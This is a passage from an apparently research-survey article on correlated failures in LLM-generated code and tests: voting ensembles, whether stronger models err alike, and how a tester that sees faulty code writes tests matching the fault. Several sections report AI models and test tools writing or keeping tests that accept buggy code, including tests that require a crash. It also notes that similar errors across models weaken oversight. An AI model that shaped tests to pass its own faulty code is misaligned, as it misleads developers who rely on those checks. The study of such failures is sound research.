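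Pairs of different models varied widely around the average. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, with an overlap of 0.80, and voting among five programs drawn from the two achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. But low overlap does not make up for weak models, and no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone.

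The same thing happens outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) similarly found that smaller models solve some programming tasks that much larger ones fail. Often at least one model gives the correct answer, but voting does not select it when a wrong answer is more common.

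Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs, from 15 problems, and found that programs that failed differently often had the same fault. In one problem, programs had to work out whether values in a grid were connected. The 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Counting shared failures would make these programs look more diverse than they are.

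The models were not the strongest available, and the contest problems may have appeared in their training data. Nogueira and colleagues argue that memorised solutions would mostly be correct and so would not enter the comparison of failures. They also selected moderately difficult problems, which leaves out the easy tasks that make up much ordinary programming. However, each problem had a precise specification and a single correct behaviour, which favoured diversity, since an ambiguous request gives models another way to make the same mistake.

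### Whether stronger models make more similar errors

If errors diverged as models improved, the problem might shrink without any special effort. The evidence conflicts.

The largest studies use multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for these factors.

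In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. They used the probability each model assigned to every answer option to calculate how much two models agreed beyond what their accuracies predict. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so the researchers do not think difficulty explains the trend.

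Both studies assume that models without shared tendencies would pick evenly among the wrong options. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares a pair's agreement with how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. High agreement can come from the question as much as from any resemblance between the two models, though a tempting wrong option is still a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another.

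For code, Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend. Their stronger models failed less like other models, while the weaker ones failed most like each other. This may be because weak models often made the same elementary errors, which the strong ones avoided. On one problem, many programs counted through a huge range step by step when a single calculation would do, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models produced none. However, repeated attempts by a single strong model failed in much the same way.

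Part of the trend may come from the statistic. Like φ, it stays low when two programs fail at very different rates, even if one fails every test that the other does. Strong models whose faulty programs fail fewer tests would score lower for this reason alone. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested commonsense reasoning in twelve models. The five most similar pairs came from the weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. That paper's measure has the same weakness, which may explain part of this pattern too.

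These results can all be true because the studies measure different things. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models get wrong and check whether the answers match. Nogueira and colleagues check whether two faulty programs fail the same tests. Stronger models could share fewer basic faults and still agree more often on the difficult cases that remain. On present evidence, greater ability does not reliably make errors more diverse, and for code it is unsettled whether errors become more or less diverse as models improve.

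The advantage of choosing a model from another company is also uncertain. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated numerical quantities, and their average errors on each question were strongly correlated. Models from the same family did not have distinguishably more similar errors than the rest. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more, by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second, but this difference was small compared with the agreement between models in general.

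### Why a test can do better or worse than a second program

When the correct result is yes or no, two wrong answers always match. A tester who confuses the two circles would expect "does not fit" for the three points above, and the faulty program would return it. Apparently, 18 of the 48 accepted programs share one fault, so a tester who works out answers the way those agents did would often approve the error. Numerical or textual results can be wrong in more ways, so a mistaken test is more likely to disagree with a mistaken program.

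To catch a fault, tests also have to include an input that triggers it. The shared fault in the agents' programs appeared on 419 inputs in a million, so 200 random tests have only about an 8% chance of including one of them. The screening tests missed the fault even though their expected results were correct.

However, a tester can choose inputs with obvious answers. Anyone who sketches three points almost in a line can see which circle encloses them without writing a general method. A tester can also find some faults without knowing the correct answer. The programs that counted step by step exceeded the time limit, so a model that made the same mistake in its own code could find it by trying a large enough number. Overlap between programs includes these failures, so it can overstate how many faults a test would miss.

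In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson suggested that if programmers are likely to make certain errors, the people who construct test data are likely to make them too. They cited a 1988 experiment by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson with eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults responsible for correlated failures. People wrote the programs and tests in that experiment, so finding out whether language models behave the same way requires running model-written tests against faulty model-written programs.

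## Faults in the code and blind spots in tests written from the same specification

In the comparison by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written from the specification alone detected the most faults, but a coder and a tester working separately can still make the same error. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking agent-produced software, treats it as an empirical question whether separate contexts are enough or the tester must also be a different model. There is little direct evidence on this question.

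### How the same error gets into the code and the tests

The cancellation function is a case of *misreading*, since the coder and the tester both take the rule to exclude the 24-hour mark.

A specification can also leave a point open, and the coder and the tester may choose the same default. Suppose a business wants fees rounded to the nearest whole euro but does not say how to round a fee of 2.50. Python's `round` function returns 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but the business may well expect 3. If the coder calls `round` and the tester has Python's behaviour in mind, the tester will set 2 as the correct result and the code will pass.

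*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes a case from cleo, a Python library for building command-line tools. One request asked for labels that turn a function into a command, and each label had to work on its own. The next request asked for the labels to work together on one function and did not mention a label used alone. GPT-5.6 concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It changed two of the labels so that they no longer worked alone, tested only the combined form and submitted the change. Four of the nine other models in the study broke the same behaviour on their first attempt. The case shows that several models can make the same wrong choice when a request leaves something unstated, although it did not involve separate contexts, because GPT-5.6 could see the code when it chose its tests.

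A *forgotten case* is one that neither the coder nor the tester thinks of. This line calculates when a yearly subscription renews:

```python
renewal = start.replace(year=start.year + 1)
```

Code that calculates a subscription's renewal date by adding one to the year of its start date works unless the subscription starts on 29 February. Python then raises an error, because the following year has no such date. The specification may leave open whether the renewal falls on 28 February or 1 March, but a crash is wrong either way. If the tester also forgets leap years, every test uses an ordinary date and passes.

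Finally, the coder and the tester may understand the request and remember the case, but use the same *wrong calculation*. Suppose a program has to report the average speed of a round trip. A driver covers 60 kilometres at 60 km/h and returns at 30 km/h. The trip takes three hours, so the average is 40 km/h. A coder who averages the two speeds gets 45, and a tester who does the same writes 45 as the expected result, so the test passes. But if the tester uses the right method and makes an arithmetic mistake, the program will almost never make the same mistake, and a correct program will fail the test.

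More test inputs can expose forgotten cases. For example, the renewal code crashes when a test includes 29 February. But more inputs do little to catch the other three kinds of error. A clearer specification prevents many misreadings and wrong defaults, but it won't correct a wrong formula.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark for test suites that coding agents write from specifications, has criteria for sorting generated tests that fail on the reference program. The test is at fault if it is based on a misreading of a sentence, depends on timing or checks for an exact value that the specification does not require. In other cases the specification itself is incomplete, ambiguous or misleading. This sorting can only find errors that the reference program does not share. A program built on the same misreading as its test would pass, as with the boundary test for cancellations. A tester who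 raises many false alarms by misreading the specification therefore has many chances to share an error with the coder.

### Telling shared errors from hard tasks

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) hypothesizes that a coder and a reviewer from the same model family are "two samples from the same prior", and that two correlated checkers together miss nearly as much as either one alone. The second claim does not follow from the first. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a second checker drawn from the same process is useless only if that process misses each fault either every time or never. Otherwise the second checker helps, by an amount that has to be measured.

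The basic measurement crosses two facts about each task, whether the code is right and whether the suite passes it.

| | Suite passes | Suite fails |
|---|---|---|
| Code is right | correct program accepted | false alarm |
| Code is wrong | missed fault | detected fault |

A high miss rate on a model's own wrong programs does not prove that the code and the tests share errors, because the model may simply write weak tests. The same suites also have to run on wrong programs by other authors. A full design is a grid in which every model's suites run on every model's programs. Here is a small grid with invented miss rates:

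| | Wrong programs by model A | Wrong programs by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Suites by model A | 30% | 45% |
| Suites by model B | 50% | 65% |

Model B's faults are harder to detect than model A's. B's suites miss 65% of B's faults and 50% of A's, and A's suites miss 45% of B's and 30% of A's. B's higher miss rate on its own faults is therefore not enough to show a blind spot. B is also the weaker tester, by 20 points on either set of programs. Subtracting the sum of the two cross-model rates from the sum of the two same-model rates cancels both effects. Both sums are 95 points, so there is no sign of shared errors in these figures. If each model missed ten points more of its own faults, the same-model rates would be 40% and 75%, and the sums would differ by 20 points, or ten per model.

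Even then, a team that uses A to write code and can choose only one tester would do better with A than with B, because A's suites would miss 40% of A's faults and B's would miss 50%. Shared errors make a model less effective as a tester, but it may still catch more faults than the alternative.

The grid also needs correct programs, because a test suite that rejects every program never misses a fault. Cuadron and Gupta used both correct and wrong programs in a grid for code review, in which ten models judged their own and each other's finished code. Three models accepted far more of their own wrong programs than of other models', but they also accepted more of their own correct ones. Four showed no clear preference for their own wrong programs.

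#### What can distort the comparison

Task difficulty is the most obvious problem. A strong model writes wrong programs mainly on hard tasks, while a weak one also makes elementary mistakes that almost any test suite would catch. A tester may therefore miss more of the strong model's faults without sharing its blind spots. Cuadron and Gupta found that difficulty is largely the same for all models. When two models both failed somewhere in the same series of 20 requests, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. A fair comparison uses tasks on which both models wrote a wrong program, and uses testers outside the grid to measure how hard each fault is to detect.

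Some faults are hard for every tester to trigger. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 500 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, with 200 wrong human submissions for each problem. The models wrote test inputs from the problem description. With one input per problem, the best model, Qwen3-32B, triggered 51% of the faults. With five it triggered 82%, but it would have triggered 97% if each input had independently had a 51% chance of triggering each fault. Two human experts, who worked on a sample of 20 problems, showed a similar shortfall. They triggered 56% of the faults with one input and 86% with five, compared with the 98% expected under independence. Because people wrote all the wrong programs, this shortfall is not evidence that a model's tests share errors with its own code.

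Models also differ in how well they test. With 20 inputs per problem, they triggered between 65% and 96% of the faults, depending on the model. A difference this large can easily affect a comparison between a model's own tests and another model's.

How well tests detect faults also depends on what the tester knows. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of 29 historical bugs in Python projects, while the projects' existing human tests detected five. But the model received each bug's description and the code change that fixed it, and the human tests were not aimed at that bug. The result shows that a model can write a good regression test for a fault that has already been found and fixed, but not that it would have found the fault unaided or that its blind spots differ from a person's.

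Finally, wrong programs have usually been filtered before anyone studies them. If an agent tests its code and repairs what fails, the faults left in the program it submits are mostly ones that its own tests missed. A new suite by the same model is then likely to do badly on those programs, even if it would have caught most of the faults in the first drafts. A study of submitted programs can correctly estimate how many faults are left for a second suite to find, but it exaggerates the general overlap between the faults in the model's code and the blind spots in its tests.

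### Suites tested on the same model's wrong programs

Cuadron and Gupta measured part of one diagonal of the grid. Their benchmark uses change requests from 140 open-source Python projects, with the original developers' tests as hidden tests. For one request per project, four models each wrote eight test suites from the specification alone. The researchers ran the suites on the developers' correct program. If a model had also written a wrong program for that request, they ran its suites on that program too.

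| | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suites that could run | 89% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Suites that passed the correct human program | 56% | 36% | 30% | 42% |
| Suites that failed the model's own wrong programs | 13% | 69% | 51% | 84% |
| 95% interval for the own-program figure | 1–29% | 43–93% | 23–78% | 67–98% |
| Projects with a wrong program by the model | 7 | 8 | 10 | 20 |

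The false alarm rates are high, with between 44% and 70% of the suites rejecting a program that passes every hidden test. A single unsupported assertion is enough to make a suite reject a correct program. The rate might be lower for a model's own correct programs, because the model would often fill gaps in the specification the same way in its code and its tests. These shared choices also make the tests miss more faults.

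Fable 5's results are the most suggestive of shared errors. Its suites rejected only 13% of its own wrong programs, but 44% of the suites rejected the correct human program. A suite that rejects correct code because of an unsupported assumption should reject most unrelated wrong programs at least as often, since they also contain a fault. Shared errors would explain the difference, because a wrong program would pass a suite containing the same error, while the correct human program would fail it.

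There is too little data to establish this. Agents in the study completed about 95% of requests given one at a time, which leaves few wrong programs to test. The 13% figure comes from seven projects, or 56 suites if every project had all eight. The 44% figure covers all the projects tested, and the seven may have had clearer specifications than average. Testing the human programs from the same seven projects would settle that point. Testing other models' wrong programs for the same requests would show whether Fable 5's suites miss its own faults in particular or subtle faults in general. Cuadron and Gupta report neither comparison.

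They also do not explain how they counted suites that could not run, which matters a great deal for Fable 5 because about 11% of its suites could not run. If those suites were counted as failing the wrong programs, they could account for nearly all of the 13%, and the working suites would have failed only about 3% of the wrong programs. If they were counted as not failing them, the figure for working suites is about 15%. Both estimates assume that broken suites were as common in the seven projects as elsewhere. For GPT-5.6, the same calculation gives a range from 35% to 67%. The false alarm rate is high under either count, since between 37% and 60% of the working suites rejected the correct program even if every broken suite was counted as rejecting it.

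Some of the programs counted as wrong may also have been correct. Cuadron and Gupta used language models to look for the causes of 4,787 failed requests in a later run with ten models. In 795 cases, about one in six, the cause given was a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. With only seven projects, one or two such cases would noticeably change the result.

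The other three models do not show Fable 5's pattern clearly. Kimi K3's suites failed wrong programs and correct ones about equally often (69% and 65%), so a failing suite was almost no evidence of whether the program was correct. GPT-5.6's suites failed correct programs more often than wrong ones (70% against 51%), but the interval for the wrong programs includes 70%. Only GLM-5.2's suites clearly failed wrong programs more often than correct ones. GLM-5.2 also had the most projects with a wrong program, so its faults may have been cruder and easier to detect.

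### Tests by a model from another provider

If a model's tests share the errors in its code, a model from another company might catch what those tests miss. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) tested this idea on five Python modules. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an initial test suite for each module. A tool then planted small faults in the code, one at a time, and recorded which ones the suite missed. A critic, either Claude Sonnet 5 again or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, received the missed faults and wrote tests to catch them, for up to four rounds.

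In the first analysis, the OpenAI critic appeared to be better than the Claude critic. It caught 217 faults that the Claude critic missed, and missed none that the Claude critic caught. If the two were equally good, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about 10⁻⁶⁵.

The difference came almost entirely from the software that ran the experiment. It cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word) and rejected the incomplete replies without recording why. The OpenAI model's replies were much shorter, so the limit removed only Claude's work. On one module, the software had rejected both of Claude's rounds. With a higher limit, each critic caught 68 of the module's 69 faults, and a difference of 32 disappeared. Another module accounted for the remaining 185, but Otterson excluded it because he could not get a valid rerun. The automatic checks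 did not detect the problem, which was found only when a reviewer of the finished analysis asked why those rounds had failed.

The corrected count was five to zero, all from one module. Equally good critics would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 16 (p = 0.0625), so the result did not meet the threshold Otterson had set in advance. The result is also weak evidence that the two critics are equal, because on three of the four remaining modules both caught at least 98.6% of the faults, which left almost no room for a difference.

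The two critics had also started from different initial suites, and the number of faults such suites caught varied a lot. In a second experiment, five initial suites that Claude wrote for the same module caught between 29 and 45 of 69 faults. Otterson therefore saved each initial suite and let both critics continue from it, five times for each of four modules. The Claude critic caught an average of 78% of the remaining faults, and the OpenAI critic caught 18 percentage points more (95% interval 4 to 35).

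One of the 20 runs accounted for 39 of the 66 additional faults. In that run, Claude's first reply broke a formatting rule and its second reached the new, higher limit. Without that run, the gap is 13 points. On one module, the OpenAI critic was ahead in all five runs, including three in which the software accepted all of Claude's replies, so the difference there probably does reflect the two models' abilities.

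But GPT-5.6 Terra may have outperformed Claude because it is a better critic, rather than a more independent one. Claude wrote every initial suite, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. If GPT-5.6 Terra is simply better at this job, it would also beat Claude at improving suites that GPT-5.6 Terra had written, which the experiment did not test. Otterson does not claim that the difference in provider caused the gap.

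The experiment also excluded most of the ways code and tests can share an error. The faults were mechanical changes to existing code, not a model's own mistakes. The critics saw each fault, and the software dropped any test that failed on the original code, which would have removed tests based on a misreading of the intended behaviour. The experiment therefore mainly measured how well the critics could find inputs that trigger a known fault.

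### Human errors and model errors

Yang and colleagues studied a different combination, with tests written by many models and faulty programs written by people. Correct human solutions supplied the expected results, so only the choice of inputs could go wrong. The best model's 20 inputs triggered 96% of the human faults, close to the experts' 97%. When the models instead saw one faulty program and had to make it fail with a single input, the best succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 93% for the experts.

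Omitted cases therefore did not seriously hinder the best model when it could write 20 inputs and somebody else supplied the answers. We don't know whether it would do as well on faults made by models. If models omit the same cases from tests as from code, their inputs should trigger fewer faults in model-written programs than in equally difficult human-written ones. The opposite is also possible, since a model may be more familiar with typical model mistakes than with the odd mistakes people make. Running the same inputs on faulty programs written by models and by people would show which effect is larger.

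*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) introduces TCGBench, a dataset for research on test generation, and SAGA, a method that combines human programming insights with a model's reasoning and produces stronger test suites. The improvement is consistent with models overlooking errors that people typically make, but it does not by itself show that generated tests catch model-like faults better than human ones, because human insights could improve a model's tests for any kind of error.

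### Test sets that favour their own author

Research outside programming has measured whether models do better on tests they wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, it ranked itself first on average.

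The comparison with code mostly concerns the texts, because running a test doesn't require a model as judge. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of the texts by having an unrelated scoring system rate the translations. Each model then ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the model was also the judge, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. Gemini, however, showed no advantage on texts in Kurdish.

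One possible cause of blind spots, similar to forgetting a case, is that the model chooses easy test inputs. When a model had to write a text together with its English translation, it wrote texts that were easier for it to translate than when it wrote only the text. Gemini's error score in Bemba fell from 8.5 to 2.7, while the drop was much smaller for GPT-4.1 and Claude. A test also needs both an input and the right answer, so if models behave the same way with code, they will tend to choose inputs whose results are easy to work out, and their own programs are likely to handle those inputs correctly. The effect may be smaller in programming, because it was strongest in languages that the models write poorly and repetitively, and they write Python very well.

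A study of code, *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. It had models create 492 new contest problems and their tests, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the main author of the problems. A version of o4-mini also ranked first, solving 70.3% of the problems against 67.7% for the runner-up, GPT-5. The ranking stayed consistent when other models wrote the problems, which suggests that o4-mini's lead did not come from being the main author.

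The tests in this study had more protection against shared errors than an ordinary generated suite. For small inputs, a model wrote a brute-force program, which is slow but simple because it tries every possibility. Zheng and colleagues discarded any faster solution that disagreed with this program, which removed solutions that shared a flaw. They then took the expected results for large inputs from a majority vote of the remaining solutions. On an existing set of human-curated problems, 94.5% of the tests produced this way were correct.

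The null result is reassuring about rankings but is weaker evidence about missed faults. A test suite could accept a few more wrong programs from the model that wrote it than from other models without changing how the models rank. Zheng and colleagues also varied who wrote the problems, which does not test whether a model's tests miss faults in its own code.

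## How seeing faulty code changes the tests

A coder and a tester who work in separate contexts can still make the same error. If the tester also sees the code, it can base the expected results on the faulty code.

A language model generates text based on everything before it, so a program in the prompt becomes evidence about what the tests should expect. This is usually good evidence, because most published code passes its tests, and a model trained on such code learns that the two agree.

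Suppose the model has to fill in the expected fee for a cancellation exactly 24 hours ahead. From the rule alone, it might write 0, the right answer, in 70% of attempts and 20 in the other 30%. Then suppose it also sees the function with `>`, which returns 20. If functions like this are right 95% of the time, Bayes' rule changes the odds from 7 to 3 in favour of 0 to about 8 to 1 in favour of 20. The numbers are invented, and a language model does not literally do this calculation, but the example shows how a reasonable inference leads the tester to the wrong answer. Trusting the code is a reasonable way to guess what a program is meant to do, but it defeats the purpose of a test because the expected result then comes from the program under test.

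### Tests from the description, the code or both

Konstantinou and colleagues measured this effect with five models on three sets of Python tasks: HumanEval+ (164 short functions), MBPP (974 introductory exercises) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that often use external libraries). Each task comes with a description, a reference implementation and hidden tests.

The models wrote ten programs per task. The researchers discarded programs that were correct, that crashed, or that failed more than half of the hidden tests. For each task, they kept the remaining program that failed the fewest tests.

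The researchers then asked for tests in fresh conversations that contained the description, the faulty code or both. In another setup, which imitated an ordinary coding session, the model received the description, the faulty program appeared as its own answer, and the user then asked for tests. The models could fix tests that did not compile, but did not revise tests to make them pass.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the code in the same session detected about 14%. In fresh conversations, detection was 13.2 percentage points lower when the models were given both the description and the code than when they were given only the description, and 15.1 points lower when they were given only the code. The models made little use of the description when they also had the code, since adding it improved detection by just 1.9 points,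 a difference that was not statistically significant for any model.

The single session did no worse than a fresh conversation with the same description and code. The presence of the code seems to cause the harm, whether or not it appears as the model's own earlier answer.

Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three common ways to improve a model's answers, all with the code in view. The model summarised the code before writing tests, reasoned step by step, or wrote tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them. None did as well as giving the model the description alone, and the table shows how many points lower each arrangement scored.

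| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and code | 9.1 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Same session as the code | 10.6 | 13.8 | 17.7 | 13.6 | 7.9 |
| Summarising first | 11.4 | 17.5 | 20.7 | 15.3 | 12.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 9.8 | 14.1 | 25.8 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Self-verification | 7.6 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 11.3 |

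Summarising might not help, because an accurate summary would state the fault as a requirement. For the cancellation function, it would say that customers pay the fee unless more than 24 hours remain.

#### Why the rates are so low

The absolute rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* collected 73,785 faulty programs that the same models wrote for similar tasks. Half of them failed about a third or more of the available tests, and about 16% failed nearly every test. Even a small test suite has a good chance of triggering faults like these. Konstantinou and colleagues removed most such programs, so the 25% and 14% rates are for faults that could survive basic testing.

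Selecting hard faults may also make seeing the faulty code look more harmful than it is for typical faults. Many tests in a suite can catch an easy fault, so a few wrong expected results matter little. But only one test may trigger a hard fault, and a wrong expected result in that test can hide it.

#### Better inputs, worse expected results

The 4,374 tests that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from the description alone detected more faults than the 7,789 it wrote with self-verification, so the description's advantage did not come from producing more tests. Line coverage was between 95% and 99% in every arrangement except the code alone, where it was lower for every model and fell to 83% for GPT-5-mini.

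Test suites written from the description alone detected the most faults, yet they often triggered the fewest. When the models could see the code, they were better at finding inputs that made the program misbehave, but they then wrote the wrong expected results for those inputs, as in the boundary test for cancellations.

The researchers also gave the models altered MBPP descriptions that left out information, used vaguer words or changed the syntax and formatting. Fault detection was still 11 to 14 points higher with tests from these descriptions alone than with tests from the full description and the code. For some models, the altered descriptions also led to better tests than the original description. However, MBPP consists of basic exercises whose purpose is easy to guess, so a vague description of a company's own cancellation policy would give the model much less to work with.

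Even the tests written from the description missed three-quarters of the faults, some of them presumably because a coder and a tester can make the same errors without seeing each other's work. Konstantinou and colleagues also did not measure false alarms directly. They counted a fault as detected if one good test in the suite caught it, even if other tests would have rejected correct code.

### The same effect in older models

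In an earlier experiment, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did measure how many individual tests were wrong. For *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, they asked eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, to write tests for 470 tasks. For each task, they chose a faulty program at random, without looking for hard faults. The table gives averages over their three sets of tasks. A test counts as correct if the correct program passes it.

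| What the model saw | Correct tests | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 72% | 69% |
| Description and correct code | 74% | 78% |
| Description and faulty code | 47% | 63% |
| Correct code | 62% | 64% |
| Faulty code | 47% | 42% |

Adding faulty code to the description raised the share of wrong tests from 28% to 53%. Hiding the code therefore reduced both missed faults and false alarms.

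Adding faulty code lowered detection by only six points here, far less than in the 2026 experiment. When the faulty code was already in view, adding the description raised detection from 42% to 63%, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues found a gain of only 1.9 points. The easier faults may explain much of the difference, since each suite had more chances to catch them.

The older models may also have used the description to work out which inputs made sense. Huang and colleagues sorted GPT-4's incorrect tests on one set of tasks by cause. When GPT-4 saw only faulty code, about half of its incorrect tests had unsuitable inputs. When it also had the description, 98% of its incorrect tests had suitable inputs but the wrong expected result. The description apparently did less to help GPT-4 get the expected results right.

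Huang and colleagues also found that showing a model faulty code instead of correct code lowered the share of correct tests by 17.1 percentage points when the code came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written it. They concluded that models are less easily misled by their own code.

That conclusion rests on averages that hide large differences between models. In several cases, the tests were more accurate with faulty code in view than with correct code. A small drop is also not necessarily reassuring, because the model may misunderstand the task and write the same wrong tests whichever program it sees. The comparison covers only the accuracy of the tests, not how many faults they detect. The 2026 experiment has since shown that a faulty program does considerable harm to the tests when it appears as the model's own answer.

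There is less evidence from real projects. Huang and colleagues started with 993 tasks from two collections of real bugs, but for most of them the models wrote no correct tests. On the 41 that remained, suites with no wrong tests detected 13.5% of the bugs when the models saw the corrected code and 7.1% when they saw the faulty code. If suites with some wrong tests also count, the figures are 35.3% and 31.0%. Seeing the faulty code lowered detection by both measures, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

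### Actual and expected behaviour

Another experiment isolates the expected result by keeping the rest of the test fixed. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed models a test and a Java method, either the original or a version with a planted fault, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. The assertion described the intended behaviour in both cases, so a model that judged it against that behaviour would accept it equally often with either version.

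All the models accepted correct assertions less often when the method was faulty. When they also saw the documentation and the rest of the class, acceptance fell from 60% to 47% for GPT-4o-mini and from 55% to 39% for DeepSeek V3. In a later run, it fell from 92% to 65% for GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers. This was the largest drop, although GPT-5-mini also accepted more correct assertions than any older model when the method was correct. A model that is better at working out what code does will be right more often when the code is correct, but it may also follow faulty code more closely.

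In one case, the correct assertion checked for the largest value that Java's `int` type can hold. The model rejected it on the grounds that the method was expected to return −2, a value it had inferred from the faulty code.

Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs barely changed the pattern, and having it summarise the method first didn't help either. Meaningful names did help. One human-written test was called `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, which describes the intended behaviour regardless of what the code does. Replacing such names with `test0` and `var0` lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by up to 15 points. Automatic test generators often use generic names like these, so a model that completes their tests has less evidence of what the programmer intended.

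### Choosing inputs and stating results

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, from September 2026, measured the two steps separately on a larger scale. It used 6,066 hard faults, meaning faults triggered by fewer than a quarter of the available tests. The researchers built each suite by drawing generated tests at random until it reached a coverage target. The target was either line coverage, branch coverage (which requires tests for both outcomes of each condition), or the share of small planted faults that the tests caught.

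On average, the suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on the target, but detected only 1% to 2%. For faults in GPT-5-mini's programs on BigCodeBench, they triggered about 80% and detected about 1%. A team that looked only at coverage, or even at whether its inputs reached the faults, would greatly overrate these suites.

To repair the expected results, the researchers then kept the inputs of the tests that triggered a fault and asked a model to write new assertions from the description, with the code hidden. In the suites chosen for catching planted faults, detection rose by about 6.6 points on average, to roughly 8%. These suites triggered 32% of the faults, so the share of triggered faults they detected rose from about one in eighteen to about a quarter. The paper's upper limit of about 30% comes from the best of 20 combinations of model and task set, where detection rose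 from 1% to 28.6%.

The rates for the other two kinds of suite did not change. The paper's explanation is that only the assertions changed, not the inputs. That is puzzling, because new assertions should affect detection however the tests were chosen. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain. But even in the best case, with triggering inputs and a description of the intended behaviour, the models usually failed to give the expected result that would have exposed the fault. Hiding the code removes one source of wrong expected results, but the model still has to work out the right ones.

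### Tools that discard failing tests

Many test generators base their tests on the code being tested. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, reviewed 20 approaches to generating assertions with language models. It found that 75% put the program under test in the prompt, while 30% included a specification and 20% included documentation. Some tools also keep only the tests that the code passes.

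Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, tested the consequences on 287 faulty programs written by students in an introductory Python course. They compared GitHub Copilot, which wrote tests without running them, with two tools that ran each test on the current code. CoverAgent discarded failing tests and told the model to avoid writing similar ones. CoverUp sent failures back to the model for repair. The researchers modified both tools to see which tests each one rejected.

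CoverAgent rejected 470 tests that found faults, meaning they failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one, and CoverUp rejected 400. Of the suites the tools kept, 60% of CoverAgent's and 68% of CoverUp's passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one. CoverUp produced no suite for 196 of the 287 programs because it could not repair the failures.

Copilot's suites failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one in 68% of cases, even though Copilot could see the code. So a model can still find faults in code it has seen. The exercises were simple, and the faults had not been selected for difficulty. Useful tests from the same models can be lost at the next step, when a tool treats every failure as an error in the test.

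Very simple code could also mislead Copilot. Mathews and Nagappan gave it a function called `find_sum` that returned `a + b + 1`, and it wrote a test that expected the sum of 1 and 2 to be 4. The function's name suggests that the extra 1 was a mistake, though without documentation it could have been deliberate.

Discarding failing tests can permanently hide a real bug. From 2016 to 2019, SymPy, a Python mathematics library, used the wrong Morse code for the digit 1. When researchers ran CoverAgent and CoverUp on the faulty version, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1. The remaining tests passed, and nothing in them indicated that the digit 1 was untested.

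A model that has to make its test pass can write the test to expect a crash, even though a crash is often the clearest sign of a bug. In one SciPy example from Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment on pull requests, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so a call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. In the experiment, between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault expected an error of some kind, compared with 3% to 9% of those that revealed a fault.

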